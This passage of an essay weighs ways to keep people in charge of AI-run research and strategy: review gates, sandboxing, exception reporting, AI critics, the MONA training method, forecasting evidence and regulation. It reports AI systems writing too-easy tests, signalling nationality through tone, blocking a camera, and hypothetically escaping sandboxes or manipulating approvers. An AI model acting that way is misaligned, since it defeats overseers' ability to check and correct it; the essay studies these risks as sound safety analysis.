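
The AI can't safely run ahead on steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model. In Understanding AI, Lee suggests putting human review just before those steps. For many high-stakes decisions, organisations already have somebody write a proposal and other people review it before anyone carries it out. For example, a medical scientist writes a detailed plan for funders and an ethics board before starting a clinical study. Lee expects AI to write more of the proposals and help people evaluate them, but he expects reviewers to keep insisting on proposals they can understand.

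Lee had tried approving each step and found it tiresome. When Claude Code requested permission to run a command, Lee often didn't understand what the command would do or why it was needed. Lee soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. Other users approve nearly all such requests and may not be reading them closely either.

This was tolerable because Claude Code could reach only the files in the folder where it was working. Some other programming agents run on a separate virtual computer and can't affect anything outside it. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each worker only the access the job requires. It is hard to apply strictly to employees, because they do many different jobs in a week. But a company can make a fresh copy of an AI for each task, give it only the files for that task, and delete the copy if the result is bad.

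In the training-cost project, the AI could run all its comparisons on a closed set of computers while people did something else. People would review the new training method before the laboratory used it on an important model. For further protection at this stage, software companies run automatic tests, keep old versions so they can reverse a change, and may release an update to 1% of users first.

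Work can still pile up waiting for review. Lee expects programmers to spend more time on review as AI takes over routine coding, but at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, finished code was waiting longer even with more people reviewing it. The arrangement also works only if the AI can't get round it. One reader replied to Lee that a highly capable AI might hack its way out of a closed environment, or persuade people to approve its plans by producing consistently good ones. Lee accepts that models can deceive people in contrived tests, but thinks the checks organisations use against self-interested employees will also limit the damage from AI. That seems reasonable for AI about as capable as the people checking it, but much less so for far more capable AI.

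Limited permissions also do little to steer the research. They control what an AI can access or change, but an AI in a closed environment can still spend a year on small improvements and never propose a different kind of model.

### Stating the aim and asking about exceptions

People could also state the aim and the limits, let the AI make the ordinary choices, and have it bring them only the exceptions. The director of the training-cost project might ask to hear about anything that would change the target, exceed the budget or start a new line of research.

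Suppose five of the project's 100 choices are important. The AI refers four of them to the director, along with 5% of the routine choices by mistake. At a quarter of a day per choice, the director spends 2.2 days on about nine choices instead of 25 days on all 100, but the AI makes one important choice without the director knowing. A more cautious AI might miss only one important choice in every four projects. If it also referred 30% of the routine choices, the director would need 8.3 days.

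The investor Peter McCluskey uses an imaginary pizza company to show how delegation grows with size. At first, the owner makes every strategic decision and tells the cooks to follow the recipe exactly. This works up to a few hundred employees, though by then supervising them takes up most of the owner's day. With thousands of employees, the owner wants them to understand the aim, including how to balance taste against health, and to work out the details themselves, but still limits long-term development to a few per cent of the company's resources. To expand further, the owner stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that promise the highest long-run profits and paying little attention to how they pursue those profits.

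By that last stage, the owner has given up the limits that Drexler wants on AI services. The owner did so for lack of attention, not under pressure from a rival. McCluskey thinks the effort of monitoring and guiding AI will similarly tempt people to give it broader goals, although the analogy is weak evidence that they will put off the riskiest steps until AI is already superhuman.

Asking about exceptions also requires somebody to notice them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams made up entirely of AI agents. A manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000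 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The other job was to build a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation.

Teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, but the gap on the news job was only 3 points. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across five Claude models.

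| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Some teams had a rule that any agent with a safety concern must report it to the manager, a simple form of asking about exceptions. On the sepsis job, neither this rule nor telling all eight agents that each was personally responsible for safety closed the gap. One likely reason is that the agents kept to their own parts and seldom ran the whole program on real data, so they often didn't see the problems they were supposed to report. In ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harmful results in only about 27% of runs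 on the sepsis job and 7% on the news job.

The safety lead was one of the eight agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that 76% of the lead's effect on the sepsis job came from more testing and from noticing and fixing more problems. They assigned the arrangements at random but only observed these behaviours, so the 76% figure is less certain than the overall effect. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.

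A laboratory could use both the specification and the safety lead without slowing down much. People could write the specification, since they would only need to do it once. But the safety lead was an AI, and it helped because it had authority over how all the parts fitted together. Giving that job to a person would bring back some of the delay, while leaving it with an AI would hand more of the integration to AI. The experiment measured whether a team behaved as well as one AI working alone, not how well people would stay in control of the team or the single AI.

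### Summaries, criticism and advice

AI can also make each human decision quicker by summarising the work and pointing out its weaknesses. Drexler suggests having AI systems criticise the plans of equally capable research systems and warn people about problems. The director could then read only the results that the critics disputed.

How much this helps depends on whether the critics make different mistakes. Earlier, about 17 of the 100 one-day results were wrong. If two critics each miss 20% of errors independently, fewer than one of the 17 will get past both on average. If they always miss the same errors, the second critic doesn't help, and more than three will get through on average. Critics built on the same model may well miss the same errors. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review one another's work did not reliably bring a team up to the standard of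 a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole program.

An AI adviser may also learn to influence the director. Suppose plan A would cut training costs by 30% and plan B by 20%, but the director has a 40% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B. Recommending A would then save 12% on average, and recommending B would save 18%. If developers reward the adviser for actual savings, it does better by recommending B, or by exaggerating the benefits of A until the director accepts it.

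Drexler's solution is to reward advice for the result it would produce if the director followed it. Plan A then scores 30 and plan B scores 20, however likely the director is to accept either, so the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. But the companies that sell AI advice may not train their AIs this way. Drexler warns that if they compete for customers, the most popular advice may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate, as already happens with news.

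### Predicting what people would approve

The quickest way to consult people is to use a model that predicts their answers. Drexler expects developers to train such models on large amounts of evidence about what people approve of. Predicting that something would concern people should be easier than predicting exactly what they would prefer, so an AI could stop and ask when it expected concern. If thousands of copies of an AI learned from one person's correction, each user would have to correct it much less often.

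This works least well when something new comes up, which is also when asking the director would be most useful. The discovery at task 38 of a way to make finished models cheaper to run might call for a decision unlike any the director has made before, so the model could be wrong without being uncertain.

A questioner in an online forum told Christiano that relying on people would leave approval-directed agents seriously weak in at least one crucial area of competition. Christiano didn't see why such an agent would be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Ideally, developers would collect or generate the feedback in advance, so that the agent wouldn't need people while it worked. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible, but thought it might not be necessary if users could tolerate oversight that added less than 1% overhead.

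An overhead of 1% could be measured in money or in time, and the two allow very different amounts of oversight. If a laboratory spends $2 million a day, 1% of its budget is $20,000 a day, enough for ten reviewers at $2,000 each. The AI's own work on the training-cost project takes two days, and 1% of that is about ten minutes. With the experiments included, 1% is about two and a half hours, enough for slightly more than one join. So a laboratory could fairly easily keep the cost of oversight within Christiano's figure, but to keep the delay within it, the laboratory would have to do nearly all its oversight beforehand or alongside the work.

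They also disagreed about how soon the AI would need wise decisions from people. Christiano guessed that there would be time for many centuries' worth of thinking, at humanity's current rate, before errors about deep philosophical questions became very damaging. The questioner replied that building large nuclear arsenals might already have been such an error.

### Rewarding steps that people can judge in advance

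People can take much longer over their judgements while a developer is training an AI than when a project is waiting for an answer. MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, uses human foresight at that stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an AI to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second part, so the AI learns to maximise

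reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

An AI trained with MONA can follow a long plan, but it learns the plan from the overseer's ratings rather than from the plan's results. It isn't rewarded for a step whose later benefit the overseer doesn't foresee. The overseer could be a person, a model of human preferences, or a research project that assesses one kind of step. Once trained, the AI wouldn't have to wait for the overseer.

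The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. It might, for example, test a counting program only on an empty list, then write code that always answered zero. The code scored well on the model's own tests but badly on a better set the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' set.

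In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model never mentioned nationality, but it learned to signal it through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its lending decision on that difference. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as high as possible without that information.

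The last setting was a simple grid where a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary program blocked the camera with one box so that it could score points for both. The MONA program pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the MONA program had to plan somewhat further ahead to do well, but could still do so without cheating.

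The model being trained went back to cheating by hinting at nationality when its ratings depended on results. In that version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a lending decision from each rewritten application, then rated the application by how good the decision was. So to keep MONA's protection, overseers have to judge whether a step looks sensible without waiting to see how it turns out. The decision after task 40 might take a year to judge by its results, but the AI would learn only what people believed about it at the time.

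The podcast host Daniel Filan was sceptical when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers. In the programming experiment, an easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one, so Filan asked why MONA didn't reward both equally. Lindner thought the AI system rating the tests probably also preferred thorough ones, though the researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered this preference realistic, because a person would also find it odd if every test used an empty list. But it means the result depended partly on how good the overseer's instincts were. Filan also raised Ngo's argument that an overseer can imagine the future wrongly, for instance by approving the opening of a book without realising it will turn into propaganda. MONA would then reward a harmful long-term plan.

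Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step. They recommend making each step as large as overseers can evaluate accurately. A one-day comparison is much easier to evaluate than a 25-day piece of research. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, because the AI won't learn excellent strategies that people can't recognise in advance. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol at Go. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For the AI of early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary and recommended better monitoring instead.

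A company might not be able to tell whether MONA was making its model perform worse. In the programming test, the model that cheated looked better on the only score its developer would normally have seen. A company that compared models by that score would choose the one that cheated, even without pressure from a rival.

### Work that people can't follow

All these arrangements depend on people being able to understand each piece of the work, or at least assess the plans for it. Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that requiring this would make AI very uncompetitive. Even on fairly simple tasks, systems that learn their own internal structure have beaten systems whose structure people designed, because people don't know which structures work best. If the same is true of research, a laboratory that lets its AI systems divide up the work and communicate however they find best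 will do better than one that requires readable reports at each stage.

Ngo also doubts that the AI coordinating the work can be as limited as the AI doing each task. Drexler relies on AI managers to turn people's assessments into decisions about what to do next. To combine many services on new problems, such a manager would need a broad understanding of the world and would probably have to follow complex plans over long periods. It might then use the other services to pursue a goal of its own. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the manager would itself consist of smaller, bounded services. In that case, they disagree about how well such a group would compete with a single system.

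Readable work has some competitive advantages too. McCluskey points out that people can more easily fix and build on a service they understand, and that better tools could help them understand more complicated ones. Software companies already accept slower releases so that somebody can review the code. The failures in the *Aligning AI Teams* experiments also came from dividing the work among agents that were each responsible for one part, and a single agent usually did better. That is a reason to let one AI see the whole project, as Ngo expects companies to do, even if its reports have to be readable.

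McCluskey still wouldn't bet on services under human control remaining competitive. If the leading developers are reasonably responsible, McCluskey expects AI services as capable as people to arrive between a few months and a decade before equally capable AI systems with broad goals of their own.

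## Does human choice of strategy still add quality?

A slow human decision is worth waiting for if it is good enough to make up for the delay. Suppose the director of the training-cost project takes five days to make the decision after task 40, work stops in the meantime, and each day of delay costs the laboratory $1 million in savings. If the right project is worth $100 million more than the wrong one, the wait pays off only if the director's chance of choosing correctly is more than five percentage points higher than the AI's. If the AI is already right 95% of the time, a director who always chose correctly would only break even.

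### Two firms, one with a human chief executive

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, imagine a contest between a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers and a firm run completely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, and that someone may build an AI that can plan years ahead. They still expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any.

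Barak and Edelman's main reason is that intelligence helps less with predictions further ahead. A complex weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage is smaller for next week. Three months ahead, neither does much better than the seasonal average. They think the economy behaves similarly. A company's strategy depends on what many people do over many years, so beyond some point a cleverer planner would predict no better than a simple rule.

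They also doubt that reinforcement learning can produce a good strategist. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts at a ten-step plan reach the end, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step plan do. The AI would have very few successes to learn from. A company also can't go back to an earlier decision and try a different one, as a chess program can with its moves.

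An AI adviser can explain its recommendations in terms of something people can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. To beat a human chief executive with such an adviser, an all-AI firm would need strategies that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of replies. The firm would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would agree to that. If a strategy has a short explanation, the human-led firm can use it too, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though people needed thousands of years to discover it.

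Barak and Edelman count scientists among the people with short-term goals, because others can judge a paper on its merits. One reader objected that science also needs long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Choosing a laboratory's research direction is closer to what Hamilton did than to writing a single paper.

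### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on raw intelligence than technical work does, and cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence. The table gives each group's average in standard deviations above the mean. A man one standard deviation above the mean scores higher than about 84% of the others.

| Occupation | Test score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
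|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. About one man in five scores as high as their average. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%. They admit that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but think this unlikely given how much companies already pay them.

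Critics replied that companies choose leaders for several qualities at once, including charisma and emotional intelligence, and few people excel at all of them. If chief executives of large companies were the top 0.1% of people in overall leadership ability, and that ability had a correlation of only 0.25 with test scores, their average score would be about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. That is almost exactly what the table shows, even though in this example a higher score always helps someone whose other qualities stay the same. Scores in the table also rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence matters.

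The scores also cover only a narrow range of intelligence. Barak replied that even if an IQ of 140 is little better than 120 for a chief executive, he couldn't rule out that something with the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000 would have a large advantage, but he saw no evidence for it. He also argued that it should be compared with a person who has AI to help with speed and memory, not with a person alone.

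The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that people could get this help so easily, because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. For example, it is hard to say what would prove that a plan for preventing biological attacks has no gaps. Barak thought people could specify the goals fairly well at least in computer security, where experts already catalogue and score weaknesses.

### Growth is not like the weather

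Kosoy also objected to the comparison with weather. A weather system keeps returning to the same range of conditions, so after a while it hardly matters how it started. But resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time before they reach any physical limit. A company that grows by 12% a year will be about 43% larger after 20 years than one that starts at the same size and grows by 10%, and neither has to predict what will happen in year 20.

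Barak replied that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable part of such growth, and that the rest is mostly noise in the long run. In the example, the rule might be to reinvest the profits, which a human chief executive can do as well as an AI. But if the extra 2% comes from choosing slightly better projects every year, better predictions one year ahead would be enough to produce a large lead after 20 years. Kosoy answered that change happens on many timescales at once, so a planner can start with the slow trends and work back to the next step.

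This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument as it applies to research. An AI that could repeatedly choose better projects wouldn't need to foresee the distant future in detail, even if they are right that nobody can.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting contests give some evidence on how far ahead skill helps people predict. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events in politics, economics and other fields. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Skill therefore extended the range of foresight fivefold, though it did not remove the limit. Nobody knows whether another fivefold gain is possible,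 but it would extend the range to about four years, which is long enough to judge many research decisions.

AI has recently caught up with superforecasters on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the first time, one system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters had still finished ahead of AI in all four of Metaculus's quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with the widest gap in the last.

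Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has reached parity. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human predictions in the July comparison date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their predictions as news arrives.

Another complaint is that AI may just copy market prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants on the same test did worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. But the superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so this is as much a reason to doubt the test as to doubt the AI.

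Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against the market. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was one of the best returns in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI would earn.

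Strategy requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. The director needs to know how much training costs would fall if the laboratory moved its computers to the other project, compared with leaving them where they are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

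Even a good conditional forecast may not identify the effect of a decision. For example, laboratories tend to abandon projects that are already failing, so those that switch may do badly even when switching helps. An AI that learned only from such cases could wrongly advise the director against switching.

People may also have overestimated how much forecasting depends on human judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) revises its writer's earlier view that AI would struggle because it lacks people's experience of how things usually go. The writer, who works with Preseen, now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the writer a week.

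Companies are already buying this kind of advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British company Mantic supplies a large American firm with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated. The firm's managers can still decide how to respond.

### What happens when AI chooses the strategy

There is less direct evidence on AI strategists. A summary of recent research by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division reports that AI models are better than people at finding possible analogies for a business problem, but not at working out which ones fit. For the training-cost project, AI might list more examples of successful changes of direction, while a person might be better at noticing that most of them came from companies with much more money.

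*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that companies will first use AI for strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest. If so, they would let AI set prices long before they let it choose a research direction.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an industry where every company uses an AI as its strategist from start to finish. Neshenko and Ryall built a model because they know of no company that does this. Each AI has a list of business models, which can contain trillions of entries. It predicts how each would perform over a limited period, chooses the one with the best prediction, observes the result and updates its predictions. It never sees what the other business models would have earned.

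Eventually the AIs predict the results of their own choices almost perfectly, and choose the option they predict is best. But their predictions about options they haven't tried can stay wrong forever. Neshenko and Ryall give an example in which two companies' AIs each choose low, medium or high output. Both AIs at first predict that low output is the most profitable, so they choose it. Each company then earns 1,013 per period, if we ignore random errors in the prices the AIs observe. Neither AI ever learns that its company could earn 1,125 by switching to medium output while its rival stayed at low.

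This outcome is good for the companies, because both would earn only 900 if they switched together. It is bad for their customers, who pay high prices even though the companies never agreed to keep them high. The same process could explain why the laboratory's AI spent a year on small improvements without learning what a different kind of model could do.

Neshenko and Ryall think people can break this pattern by adding a new business model to the AI's list, or a new kind of result for it to track, so that it has to start learning again. They argue that people, unlike present AI, can sense that their list of options is incomplete and search for what is missing.

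However, the model assumes this human advantage rather than testing it. Neshenko and Ryall call this their most controversial assumption and leave open whether it will continue to hold. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes giving up a similar doubt about whether AI could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, after AI solved important open problems in mathematics. If AI can add good new options to its own list, people lose the special role they have in the model.

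Managers might not use their advantage anyway. In the model, a manager looks for a new business model only if

ηδ^d(2ω − 1)s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δ^d)V

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving if it does, and d is the number of years the market then takes to settle. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars now. ω is the chance that the market returns to its comfortable state rather than to fierce competition. K is the cost of searching, φ is the loss from disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

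Suppose the search has a 50% chance of saving $10 million a year, the market would take two years to settle, δ is 0.9 and ω is 0.8. The left side is $24.3 million. If searching and disruption together cost $5 million and carrying on is worth $100 million, the right side is $14.5 million, so the manager searches. If carrying on is worth $300 million, the right side is $33.5 million, and the manager leaves the AI alone. People therefore have less reason to interfere when the AI is doing well, even if a better strategy exists.

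A new competitor has no comfortable profits to protect, so human-led companies could gain by trying what the AIs have ignored. But people wouldn't need to make every strategic choice. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* recommends letting AI choose frequently among known options, while managers occasionally review whether the list of options should change. The director could do this in the monthly review.

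### When people revise strong AI work

Human involvement can also make good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Yale University with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier contract. Some worked alone, and others used one of 13 AI models. Experts graded the results out of 7. For the analytical tasks, which didn't require outside software, Merali also collected answers from AI models working alone.

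| Who did the analytical task | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People using weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People using the strongest models | About 4.3 |

People improved the work of weaker models but brought the work of the strongest models down to the same average. Participants doubled their pay if they got a grade of 5 or more, so many of those with the best models would probably have earned more by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people can improve AI work only when it is slightly better than their own.

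The trial did not test human review of finished work, though. Participants used a chatbot to produce their own answers, and some may not have given it the whole task or used everything it wrote. Asking a director to approve or reject a complete plan might do less damage to quality. The tasks also took only 26 minutes on average, and the graders judged documents rather than the results of following them, so an AI could write a better strategy report than a consultant without its strategy working any better.

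Still, a reviewer's job gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI chooses correctly between two projects 90 times out of 100, and the director notices and corrects half of its ten mistakes. The review improves the results only if the director overrules fewer than five of the 90 good choices. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the director still catches half of its mistakes, the review makes things worse once the director overrules more than about one good choice in 200. In chess, people already do more harm than good by overruling the AI.

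A director might improve some decisions by knowing something the AI doesn't, such as what an important customer said in private. But giving the AI that information would often work just as well. The director's review of strategy could also make decisions worse for a long time without anyone noticing.

### Predicting results and deciding what to want

Besides helping to find the right answer, people contribute to strategy by saying what they want. Suppose plan A would cut training costs by 30% with a 10% chance of a serious accident, and plan B would cut them by 20% with a 1% chance. Assume the AI has predicted all four numbers perfectly. If an accident is as bad as losing L percentage points of savings, plan A is worth 30 − 0.1L and plan B is worth 20 − 0.01L, so plan A is better only if L is below about 111. L depends on what people value, so it can't be derived from forecasts of costs or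 accidents.

A person who predicts worse than the AI can therefore still have good reason to make the choice, for instance from a menu of options like Drexler's. The AI could learn to predict what value of L the director would choose, but that wouldn't give it the right to choose. Even a very accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election, because voters can change their minds and the election's result gets its authority from their votes.

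Many strategic judgements mix prediction with preference. Barak and Edelman observe that a great chief executive's gut feeling is often about which measures matter most, such as market share or short-term profit. Favouring market share is partly a prediction that it will bring larger profits later, and AI may become better at that part. It can also reflect a preference for building a large company over paying the owners now. The owners can settle that part only by saying what they want.

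This suggests dividing authority by the kind of decision. Gans proposes something similar for companies, with AI gaining more control as it proves effective. People could still set goals and limits after handing most of the forecasting to AI. This would cause little delay if they stated their priorities in advance. But a director who can't check the accident estimate could choose L freely and still end up with the plan the AI favoured.

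How much the second contribution matters also depends on whose wishes count. If a company's owners care only about profit, they can say so in one sentence and leave the rest to AI. But outsiders, who might suffer most from an accident, could want a much higher L.

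## Can regulation remove the advantage of handing over?

Outsiders who might suffer from an AI's mistakes have no vote on whether a company hands strategy to it. A government acting for them can reduce what the company gains from doing so, either by making the handover more expensive or by making speed less valuable.

In the two-company game, being faster than the rival is worth 2, and a company that hands over loses e through the AI's mistakes. If the government adds a penalty t, a company gains from handing over only when e + t is below 2. With e at 1, any penalty above 1 keeps people in charge at both companies. Each then earns 3 instead of 2 and nobody pays the penalty, so both companies have reason to support the law. But companies respond to the penalty they expect, so if inspectors would catch only one handover in ten, the fine would have to be more than 10.

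A compulsory delay reduces the advantage of handing over only if it adds more time to AI-led projects than to human-led ones. With ten-day pieces and 30 days of experiments, the training-cost project takes 34.5 days when people combine the results and 32 when AI does. If the law made every laboratory wait five days before using its finished result, the totals would rise to 39.5 and 37 days. The AI-led laboratory would still be 2.5 days ahead, so the temptation to hand over would be as strong as before.

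Suppose the law instead requires a half-day pause after each of the ten pieces. People need a quarter of a day for each join, so they can finish during the pause, and both laboratories take 37 days. Both are slower, but keeping people in charge no longer puts a laboratory behind.

### How markets have blunted speed

Stock exchanges have a similar problem, because trading firms race to be a few millionths of a second faster than one another. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carries them all out together at a single price. A firm that is 5 millionths of a second faster than its rival gains only if news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in 20,000. Otherwise both orders are in the same batch,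 and the firm offering the better price wins.

In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where participants could pay for a faster connection. Participants spent less on speed under batch auctions, and transaction costs were lower. For real markets, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races in London would cut the cost of trading by 17%, though this figure comes from a calculation, not a trial.

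Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. So a large market can run on batch auctions, but an exchange may not choose to use them. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions, because they make money by selling fast connections and data. If they are right, a regulator would have to impose batch auctions.

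A customer could use the same method with the $500 million contract from the earlier example. If the first laboratory to finish wins, a lead of 2.5 days is enough to win the contract. If the customer instead compares bids every 30 days and takes the best, the faster laboratory gets into an earlier round only about one time in 12. Otherwise both bids are in the same round, and if they are equally good, each has an even chance. The faster laboratory's chance of winning falls from 100% to about 54%, so a slightly better strategy could easily be worth more than the 2.5-day lead.

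Circuit breakers slow the market only in an emergency. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. One explanation is that investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it stops them from selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows how this can happen.

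For AI research, an equivalent rule might pause a project when a model fails a safety test, which would give people time to think when they most need it. The rule would do little to reduce the advantage of working faster the rest of the time. Laboratories that expected a pause might also rush to finish their largest training runs before it began.

### Does the law require a person to decide?

A rule that keeps people in charge of strategy has to require a person to make the decisions. If it requires only a signature, a company can let AI decide and have somebody sign. Existing rules differ a good deal in which of these they require.

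| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but not applied until December 2027 at the earliest | Be able to override the AI. In most cases, neither a decision nor a signature on each result |
| Delaware's law on company directors | In force | Vote, after becoming informed. In practice, often little more than a signature |
| Promises of human control over nuclear weapons | Political commitments without inspections | Decide whether to use the weapons |

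Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. A company could meet these requirements even if its staff accepted every recommendation the system made.

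The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision when AI identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

EU governments have also delayed the start date, giving final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, 16 months later than first planned, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Choosing a laboratory's research direction is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably won't affect it even after those dates.

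Company law deals with strategy more directly. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person (a human). California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. But a Delaware board can have others run the business under its direction, and the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. If an officer presents an AI's plan, the board can approve it electronically without meeting.

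Directors can consent in advance to an action that takes effect when a particular event happens, up to 60 days later. The director of the training-cost project could have the board approve a change of project now, to take effect if the first 40 tasks disappoint. This is Drexler's idea of deciding in advance. It removes the delay and keeps the human decision, though the procedure would work just as well if the board had not thought about the plan at all.

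Courts require somewhat more from directors than a signature. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state then let companies excuse directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness. So a director who signs whatever the AI proposes often takes only a small legal risk.

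The clearest promises to leave a decision to humans concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. No treaty enforces these promises, and a president who has only minutes to respond to an AI's warning may do little more than confirm it.

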